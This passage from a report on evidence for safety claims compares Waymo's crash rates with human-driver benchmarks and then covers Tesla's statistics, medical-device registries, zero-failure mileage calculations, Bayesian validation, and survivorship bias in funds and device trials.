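The third step is necessary because police records of human driving leave out most minor bumps. It is also subjective, so at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, and all three discussed the rest. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them for 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. Their judgements therefore matched what people actually report, though far from perfectly.

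Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the period. Human drivers in the same urban areas covered about 222 billion miles and had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. (Both figures leave out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.) The study's counts allow three comparisons, depending on which Waymo crashes are included:

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
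|---|---|---|---|
| All on public roads | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable: yes or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police-reportable: yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues used the middle row. The top row is not a fair comparison because it counts every scrape of a Waymo car but only those human crashes that were reported to the police. But anyone who divided the reported crashes by the published miles would get the top row's result. The middle row's 95% interval runs from 60% to 75% lower. Mistakes in judging which crashes a person would have reported could add to that uncertainty.

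The results varied widely between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% above the human rate, but that result rests on two crashes. (The paper prints 3%, apparently because of rounding.) The 95% interval for Waymo's rate there runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate.

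Most of the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco comes from the benchmarks. Arizona's police records include crashes with as little as $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000. This may partly explain why the human crash rate in Phoenix is almost twice as high. The San Francisco benchmark also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, but Waymo drove mostly in the city itself.

Pooling the cities made little difference to the overall figure, even though San Francisco accounted for 32% of Waymo's miles but only 12% of the human miles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84, which puts Waymo's rate 67% below it instead of 68%.

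Errors in mileage estimates can be harder to spot than errors in crash counts. Between 2023 and 2024, estimated human driving in Phoenix fell from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion miles while the number of crashes barely changed, so the human crash rate seemed to rise by 22%. In San Francisco, the mileage estimate rose sharply. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in how the states report traffic, though their checks suggested that this did not alter the overall finding. Waymo's own crashes nearly tripled over the same period, from 16 to 47, but its miles more than quadrupled, so its crash rate fell by a third.

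### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison that covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. It relies mainly on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which take less judgement to identify than police-reportable crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
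| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The method follows peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent paper and covered 56.7 million miles. The researchers take police-reported crashes and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so in 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company that counts each of its own crashed cars needs the higher figure as its benchmark.

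It is easy to confuse a rate of involvement in fatal crashes with a death rate. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had a higher death rate than average drivers. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. But Waymo's figure includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whereas the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Two crashes are also far too few to show whether Waymo's rate is higher.

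Waymo next adjusts the benchmark for where in the city its cars drive. In simplified form, the calculation is

B = Σ (mₖ / M) hₖ

where hₖ is the human crash rate in map square k, mₖ is the number of miles Waymo drove there and M is its total mileage. If a square accounts for 10% of Waymo's miles, it makes up 10% of the benchmark B, even if few other people drive there. Dense districts have higher crash rates and robotaxis spend much of their time in them, so the adjustment can raise the benchmark considerably.

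Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues used. Waymo raises its benchmark because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, but the same adjustment would only raise 1.27 to 1.87. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave the most weight to the streets where its cars drive.

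Even against the lower IIHS benchmarks, Waymo's injury rates are 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. The data being compared cover different periods, and the comparison is harsh on Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that might never have reached the police. Waymo therefore has an advantage on either benchmark, but the size of that advantage depends on which is used. In San Francisco, it is 90% on Waymo's benchmark and 47% on the IIHS one.

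### Objections and replies

Under-reporting of crashes makes human drivers look safer than they are, and the corrections for it are uncertain. Waymo concedes that under-reporting may vary from place to place, so a national correction may be wrong for its cities. Without the correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks are not corrected for under-reporting, and they show reductions at least as large as the one for injuries overall.

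Road type is a harder problem. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that comparing Waymo's cars with ordinary driving was unfair because they had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Removing freeways from both sides of the comparison and weighting by location partly addresses this. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Crashes tend to be milder on slow streets and more frequent on crowded ones, so it is hard to say whether the remaining bias favours Waymo or human drivers.

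The adjustment also omits time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the public estimates of human mileage are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match them hour by hour. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of human crashes happened in the dark. Waymo's cars may have driven more at night, in which case the benchmark is too low and understates their advantage, or they may have been worse at driving in the dark. Researchers would need mileage for each hour to tell these explanations apart.

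The average driver is the right standard for estimating what happens if driverless cars replace typical driving. Some critics object to it because the average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars, and it does not show whether driverless cars match an attentive person in a new car. Insurance data help show how much the age of the car matters. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of Waymo's first 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than drivers overall and 86% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. For bodily-injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%. Newer cars therefore account for little of the gap.

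No comparable public benchmark exists for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would also be a useful comparison, since many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have ridden with one. But Waymo has found no public data on these drivers' crashes and miles that cover a wide range of outcomes.

Waymo's injury figures are lower partly because its cars often drive empty, with no occupants who could be injured. The engineer Philip Koopman told Zipper that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. But empty cars cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. A regulator could therefore include at least one outcome that does not depend on how many people were present.

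Finally, Waymo supplies its own mileage. Liu said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and did not have the raw data, but Waymo replied that it publishes crash and location data online. The mileage would have to be badly wrong to reverse the IIHS result, because with 64 crashes, Waymo would match the human rate only if it had driven 15.8 million miles instead of 50 million. A regulator could still check a sample of odometers. California's new rules at least make companies answerable to the DMV for the totals they file.

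### When the road mix changes the verdict

Suppose an automated fleet has 270 crashes in 90 million miles on city streets and eight in 10 million miles on freeways. Human drivers in the region split their miles evenly between the two.

| | City streets | Freeways | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated fleet, crashes per million miles | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.78 |
| Human drivers, crashes per million miles | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.50 |

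On all roads together, the fleet looks 11% worse than human drivers, although it does better on each type. Its overall rate is higher because it does most of its driving where crashes are common. To correct for this, the regulator can give the human rates the fleet's road mix:

0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 3.7

The fleet did 25% better than the benchmark of 3.7 for people driving the same mix of roads.

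A regulator deciding whether to let the fleet drive anywhere might instead want to know how it would do on the mix of roads that humans drive. Weighting the fleet's rates equally gives 1.9 crashes per million miles, 24% below the human rate of 2.5. This percentage is similar to the previous one but much less certain, because half the weight is now on the freeway rate, which is based on eight crashes. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.35 to 1.58, so the fleet could be worse than human drivers on freeways.

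Reweighting requires human crash rates for each type of road. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides separate benchmarks for freeways and surface streets in several American urban areas so that researchers can later assess freeway driving. Publishing a benchmark before the results exist also makes it harder to adjust afterwards. The authors all work for Waymo, but they used public data, so a regulator could recalculate the benchmarks itself.

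### Why Tesla's comparison answers a different question

Tesla has long published the number of miles its cars travel between crashes with driver assistance switched on, next to a national average for all cars. These are Level 2 systems, so the figures measure a person and a machine driving together. If a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100, the pair will have one crash per million miles, compared with 100 for the same system without the driver.

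Supervision can also worsen outcomes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that monitoring a partly automated car is monotonous, which can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A supervised system's record therefore cannot show whether the system would perform better or worse alone.

The comparison with a national average also doesn't show whether the assistance helps. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and freeways are an obvious place to use it. At the human crash rates from the example above, a system with no effect on safety would have 1.3 crashes per million miles if drivers used it for 90% freeway and 10% city miles, which is 48% below the average of 2.5. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average car. For years, Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while its national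 average came from police reports, which include many milder crashes.

Miles between crashes is an awkward unit even when the data are sound. In Waymo's example, one system improves from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first cuts its crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

A better test of driver assistance would compare the same drivers on the same roads with the system on and off. Ideally, Tesla would switch it on at random times for drivers who agree. A regulator judging a driverless car needs data from miles driven without a driver. Tesla runs a small robotaxi service, but an IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was too little data on it to draw conclusions.

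Waymo's record also reflects help from remote staff, who can advise its cars in confusing situations. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings argues that a safety claim is incomplete without information about that help. An outside auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry practice, but that finding does not show how often the cars needed it. Including the number of requests per thousand miles would make the record more useful, because a company's crash rate may rise if it expands its service faster than its remote staff.

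### Device reports and registries

Reports of harm from medical devices also lack a denominator. American manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes many of these reports in a database called MAUDE, but cautions that the reports alone cannot show how often a device fails.

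Suppose the database has 300 reports about one hip implant and 60 about another. If surgeons have put in 100,000 of the first and 5,000 of the second, the reported rates are 0.3% and 1.2%, so the implant with fewer reports has the higher rate. This comparison assumes that doctors are equally likely to report problems with either implant. Publicity about a recall, for example, can prompt many reports of old injuries. A report also does not establish that the device caused the harm.

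Sales figures give only a rough denominator, because some of the devices a manufacturer ships stay on a shelf, and some patients die or have the device removed. The length of use also matters. If 2% of patients with one implant have needed another operation after one year, and 4% of patients with a different implant have needed one after five years, the first implant may well be worse. Analysts therefore often measure exposure in patient-years. Following 1,000 patients for five years gives up to 5,000 patient-years.

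A registry collects this information from the start. The hospital enters every patient at the time of the operation, along with the exact model, the surgeon and the patient's condition, and the registry then tracks the outcome. It includes patients whose implants work as well as those whose implants fail, and it also includes patients with rival models, who can serve as a benchmark.

Hip registries can give a clear warning about a new implant, but someone still has to act on it. In 2007, Australia's national joint registry identified an unusually high rate of repeat operations among patients with DePuy's ASR implants, which had metal surfaces that rubbed against each other. DePuy recalled the implants worldwide in August 2010, after data from the registry for England and Wales showed that 12% to 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

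In 2012 Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, agreed to pay for a new type of heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel, but only if the hospital and its heart team took part in a national registry. This gave hospitals a strong reason to enrol all their patients, including those who did badly.

Someone still has to choose the outcomes carefully. A hip registry that counts only repeat operations as failures will record a success for a patient who is in constant pain but too frail for more surgery. Asking patients about pain and mobility would catch some of these cases. The registry can also lose track of patients, including those who move abroad, and linking it to hospital and death records would reduce losses within the country. Both steps are easier to arrange before the first operation, while the hospital can still ask for the patient's consent and record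 how well they walk.

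## How much experience is enough

A registry that includes and follows every patient may still be too small to show that a harm is rare. If the first 50 patients with a new implant all survive, the true death rate could still be almost 6%. How much use a regulator needs to see depends on how rare the harm is and how strong a claim the regulator wants to make.

### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability of a failure in one unit of use, such as a patient, a mile or a trading day. If failures are independent, the chance that n units all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

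(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n units of use without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate a clean run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. A thousand patients without a death therefore put the bound at 0.3%, and 250 cases without a failure, about the number of trading days in a year, put it at 1.2%. To show that its failure rate is below p, a firm needs about 3/p units of use without a failure.

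*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Matching the human rates for more common harms would take far less driving, 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash.

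Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and therefore of failing the test. A regulator can allow for deaths by requiring more miles: 435 million with one death, 578 million with two and 711 million with three.

However, those totals hold only if the regulator fixes the length of the test in advance. Suppose a firm that has a death in the first 275 million miles may continue to 435 million, and then to 578 million if it has another. It then gets three chances to pass, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

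### Why modest improvements take billions of miles

Showing that a rate lies below some limit is easier than measuring it. If a fleet has x deaths, the 95% interval for its death rate extends by a proportion of about 1.96/√x on either side. To get within 20%, a regulator needs

x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

If a fleet of cars has the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. Estimating it to within 10% takes four times as many deaths, and so four times as many miles.

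Showing a modest improvement is harder still because the regulator has to distinguish two similar rates. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%. The 0.842 gives the test a power of 80%, meaning that it will detect a real improvement four times out of five. For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. For one with 5% fewer, it is 215 billion. Leaving out the 0.842 brings the 11 billion down to 5 billion, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time.

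Because the formula squares the gap between the rates, proving a large improvement takes much less driving. If a fleet really had 80% fewer deaths, 578 million miles would give it an 87% chance of proving that it was safer than human drivers. (This figure comes from exact probabilities because the formula is unreliable with so few deaths.) A regulator may learn fairly soon that a technology is much safer, but it could wait decades to confirm a slight improvement. By then the benchmark may have changed, as it did when the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

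Kalra and Paddock's times assume a fleet of 100 cars. Jones (2025) called that fleet size silly in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. Jones is right about the time, but the estimate would still require the same number of deaths, about 96 at the death rate for human drivers. A bigger fleet also exposes more people to a fault before anyone has time to notice it.

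### What 271 million miles can support

Waymo has driven almost as far as the zero-failure test requires, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026, and the total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June. It therefore added roughly 50 million miles in a quarter, about nine times the pace of Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet.

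Public accounts describe two fatal crashes in that period. *Waymo Crash Data*, a page by the law firm DAM Firm, lists a January 2025 collision in San Francisco involving a Tesla reportedly travelling at about 98 mph. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car in Tempe, Arizona. The car was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian, according to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that the impact threw the motorcyclist, who later died in hospital, into the path of another car.

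Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its other figures limit how many there can have been. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. Its city figures suggest that two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. The three could include both known fatal crashes and at most one other. This count could be incomplete, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot get the police report in time.

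The record supports very different conclusions for different harms:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 3 | 92% lower to 144% higher |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 85% to 99% lower |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 79% to 85% lower |

The top row uses the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the other two use Waymo's local benchmarks. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the benchmarks.

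The record shows very little about deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes in this distance 43% of the time. The comparison is also somewhat unfavorable to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death only once. Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need 578 million miles to show that it was no worse than the national rate. At its recent pace, it would reach that mileage around the end of 2027. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August 2026, after a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting that crash would raise the requirement to 711 million miles, which Waymo would reach in the second half of 2028.

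The result for serious injuries is much firmer. Even if Waymo had ten times as many of these crashes, the upper end of the interval would be about 43, well below the 58 expected, so missing police reports are unlikely to change that result. For ordinary crashes, a fifth of the mileage was enough. The IIHS study found a clear difference with 64 crashes in 50 million miles.

Deaths may not have fallen as much as serious injuries. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, whereas the benchmarks suggest that about one in 20 is fatal for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to support a conclusion, but there is a plausible explanation for the difference. A careful automated driver may prevent most crashes that begin with its own mistakes, and violent collisions caused by other people may then make up a larger share of the rest.

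A regulator also cannot just remove the crashes that other drivers caused. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Human drivers also get hit from behind, so removing such crashes from Waymo's record alone would make Waymo look safer compared with them than it is.

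### Updates and shared faults

These calculations assume that the system and its operating conditions stay the same and that failures are independent. Robotaxi companies frequently change their software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the version of the software that the claim is about.

If Waymo's 271 million miles were spread evenly over ten releases, each would have 27 million. Even with no deaths, the upper bound for a single release would be 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Waymo pools data from its releases because splitting it would weaken the statistics, and it notes that researchers also pool data from different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the fleet's record so far, but the next release may behave differently.

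Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles on software that causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, then 25 million miles on an update that causes 5 deaths per 100 million. On average, the fleet will have 2.5 deaths in 275 million miles, or 0.91 per 100 million. That combined rate is lower than the rate for human drivers, even though the updated software's rate is more than four times theirs.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) give one reason the overall rate might stay fairly constant. A car may have a simpler safety system that stops it when the main software fails, and engineers can leave this system unchanged when they update the rest. But an update can also change which failures the safety system has to catch, so the researchers treat a constant rate only as a first approximation.

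A change in conditions has a similar effect. None of Waymo's five reported cities gets much snow, so its record is almost no evidence of how its cars would drive in snow. Cars can also leave their operating domain by accident. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Millions of miles on city streets had given the company little experience of that situation.

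Failures are less likely to be independent among robotaxis than among human drivers. One driver's lapse does not make a stranger across town more likely to have the same lapse, but robotaxis in a fleet run the same software and can share its faults. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation that covered an estimated 3,067 vehicles, because they all used the same driving system. The Chinese company Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles two months before its robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan in April 2026. Some stopped on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

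Suppose a fleet has the same average death rate as human drivers, but a shared fault causes its deaths in groups of ten. One such disaster would happen every 917 million miles on average, and the fleet would have a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. A regulator would need 2.75 billion miles without a death to get the same assurance as before.

For some faults, miles are the wrong unit of experience. If 3,000 cars run for a year, the fleet gains 3,000 car-years of exposure to burst tyres but only one year of exposure to a failure of the servers they all depend on. If no server failure occurs that year, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about three a year. A firm could learn more about such failures by cutting the connection in a controlled test than by adding cars.

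### Using what engineers knew beforehand

Some targets are so strict that driving or flying alone can never show they have been met. Littlewood and Strigini argued this in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using commercial aircraft as their example. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that accidents happen less than once in a billion flying hours takes 3 billion hours without an accident, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. In an exchange with Jones, Strigini recalled their conclusion that flying before certification added almost nothing to people's existing confidence. They also thought the other evidence for such claims was not good enough.

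Before a car goes on the road, engineers test its parts, run simulations and check its safety systems. Bayesian inference can use this evidence to set a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and then update it as results arrive. But when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an analyst who has to specify one in full will usually add assumptions that the evidence does not support.

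Zhao and colleagues, who include Strigini, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits. In their main example, it works as follows:

1. State the claim. Here it is that the car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate p, and the assessor wants to be 95% confident of it.
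2. Set an engineering goal, ε, and judge how likely it is that the car has met it. The goal here is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident, so θ = 0.9.
3. Find the least favourable prior. For a record with no deaths, it puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the human rate. Among unacceptable rates, one just above the limit is the hardest to rule out with a clean record.
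4. Update the prior with n death-free miles. The confidence in the claim is then

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting c to 0.95 and solving for n gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence:

| Confidence before driving that the goal has been met | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
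| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

In the 90% case, the driving only has to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the road test alone would be a weak safeguard. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise concludes that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, Zhao and colleagues' calculation requires one mile less than Kalra and Paddock's.

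The result therefore depends on whether 90% prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest finding out what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. That may be possible for a simple emergency-stop system with a long history, but it is much harder for a new kind of driving software. The firm that wants permission also has a reason to choose a high number. A regulator could ask for the calculation at several levels of prior confidence and have someone outside the firm judge the evidence for each.

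With the same assumptions, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, and two raise it to about 3 billion. Once there is a death, the least favourable prior shifts the 90% to a nearly perfect car, with one death in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues allow. A death is almost impossible for such a car, so it counts as strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones.

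That lower limit is hard to defend if the count includes every fatal crash, because a perfect driver can still be hit by someone doing 98 mph. Changing the limit to one death in a trillion miles reduces the mileage required after one death from 1.6 billion to about 920 million, even though nobody could distinguish the two limits by road testing. Unavoidable crashes also make the goal of being 100 times safer questionable. An assessor would do better to set both the goal and the lower limit for crashes that the car could have prevented, and to compare them with a human benchmark for the same kind of crash.

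Zhao and colleagues also extended the method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. It needs so many because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. A small doubt about each update can therefore remove much of the benefit of a firm's earlier record.

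The table below gives the exposure needed to support several claims at 95% confidence, assuming a stable system and independent failures. It uses a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

| Claim | Exposure needed |
|---|---|
| Complications affect fewer than 1% of patients, with none seen | 300 patients |
| Injury rate no higher than human drivers', with none seen | 3.9 million miles |
| Injury rate 20% lower than human drivers' (80% power) | 161 million miles |
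| Death rate no higher than human drivers', with none seen and 90% prior confidence in a car 100 times safer | 69 million miles |
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', with none seen and no prior evidence | 275 million miles |
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', with two deaths seen | 578 million miles |
| Death rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles |
| Death rate 20% lower than human drivers' (80% power) | 11 billion miles |
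| Less than one aircraft accident per billion hours, with none seen | 3 billion hours |

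## Finding the failures that the record leaves out

A record of 300 patients without a complication supports a claim that the complication rate is below 1% only if it covers everyone the firm treated. Failures can go missing in three ways. An adopter may close or leave the market before anyone collects its last results. A firm may finish a trial, dislike the outcome and not report it. Or it may make several attempts and show the regulator only the best one. Every figure in such a record can still be correct. The UK sandbox's 90% success rate, for example, was correct but left out firms that did not complete a test. An auditor therefore needs a list of every attempt as well as the recorded results.

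### Investment funds that closed or never opened

Finance provides the clearest measurements, because funds that closed often left returns that researchers can compare with the survivors'. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) summarises several estimates for mutual funds. Malkiel found that counting only funds that had survived ten years raised the average return by 1.4 percentage points a year. Elton, Gruber and Blake put the bias between zero and two points, and Brown and Goetzmann put it at 0.8. They also found that funds that closed had done worse than average in each of their last three years, so a list of current funds omits years of poor results.

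A fund company can also hide failures before the public knows about them. In a practice called incubation, the company starts several funds privately, opens the successful ones to the public along with their history, and quietly closes the rest. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk, while they were private. The incubated funds attracted more money when they opened to the public, but their advantage then disappeared. Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its performance as a public fund was mediocre.

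Luck may not be the only reason for the reversal. *Star Creation*, a critique of incubation, points out that some companies subsidise funds during incubation and stop when they sell the funds to the public. Companies also don't always choose the funds with the best returns. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the released funds had underperformed in incubation, often in categories that attract a lot of money.

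Evans also tested ways to remove the bias. Filtering funds by age, or by the date they received a ticker (the code investors use to look up a fund), worked, but leaving out small funds did not. A regulator could similarly ignore any results from before a firm announced its trial.

### How far luck can carry the best of many

Suppose a company starts 20 funds with no skill, whose yearly returns vary around the market average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the returns are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected lead of the best of n funds is

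L = σ ∫ z n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where σ is the standard deviation, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the chance that a fund scores below z. The last factor is the chance that all the other funds score lower. For 20 funds the integral is 1.87, so the best is expected to beat the average by about 19 percentage points.

| Funds started | Expected lead of the best | Chance that at least one leads by 20 points |
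|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2% |
| 2 | 6 points | 4% |
| 5 | 12 points | 11% |
| 10 | 15 points | 21% |
| 20 | 19 points | 37% |
| 50 | 22 points | 68% |

The lead grows quickly over the first few attempts and then slowly. To make a reasonable correction, a regulator needs to know whether there were 2 attempts or 20, but not whether there were 20 or 25. A longer record shrinks the lead. Over four years, the standard deviation of a fund's average return falls by half, and the best of 20 leads by about 9 points a year.

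Evans's 3.5% is much smaller than these figures, as one would expect if companies start fewer funds, release several of them, and sometimes choose them for reasons other than returns.

### Hedge funds that choose when to report

Hedge funds can choose whether to report their returns to commercial databases. Aiken, Clifford and Ellis (2013), in *Out of the Dark*, assembled returns that funds had never reported to these databases. Funds that reported performed significantly better than funds that did not.

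The timing of reports adds to the bias:

- Funds tend to join after doing well. LeCompte, in *Dark Hedge Fund Performance*, summarises a study by Agarwal, Fos and Jiang of 77 funds whose average returns fell by 0.9 percentage points a month after they began reporting.
- A fund that joins can often add its earlier returns, which it is more likely to do if they were good. Aggarwal and Jorion estimated that this "backfill" overstates performance by about 5% a year, according to LeCompte.
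- Managers can delay bad news. Aragon and Nanda (2017), in *Strategic Delays and Clustering in Hedge Fund Reported Returns*, found that funds reported poor months late, sometimes together with better months that followed.
- Many failing funds stop reporting. Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Returns Dragged Down by ‘Hidden Bias’* describes a study in which funds in their last 12 months earned 0.54 percentage points a month less than others, or about 6 points a year.

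When failing funds stop reporting, the effect on the industry's average return depends on how many there are. If a tenth of funds are in their final year and none of them report, the average will look about 0.6 points too high. But a successful fund may also stop reporting because it has no room for more investors, so a regulator should find out why each firm left the record before assuming it failed.

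### Device trials that never reached a journal

The FDA receives the main trials behind a high-risk device, but doctors, insurers and foreign regulators may rely on journals. The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) describes how Chang and colleagues looked for publications of the trials behind 106 heart devices that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010. By the end of 2012, researchers had published about half of the trials. In those publications, 45% of the main results matched the results the FDA had received.

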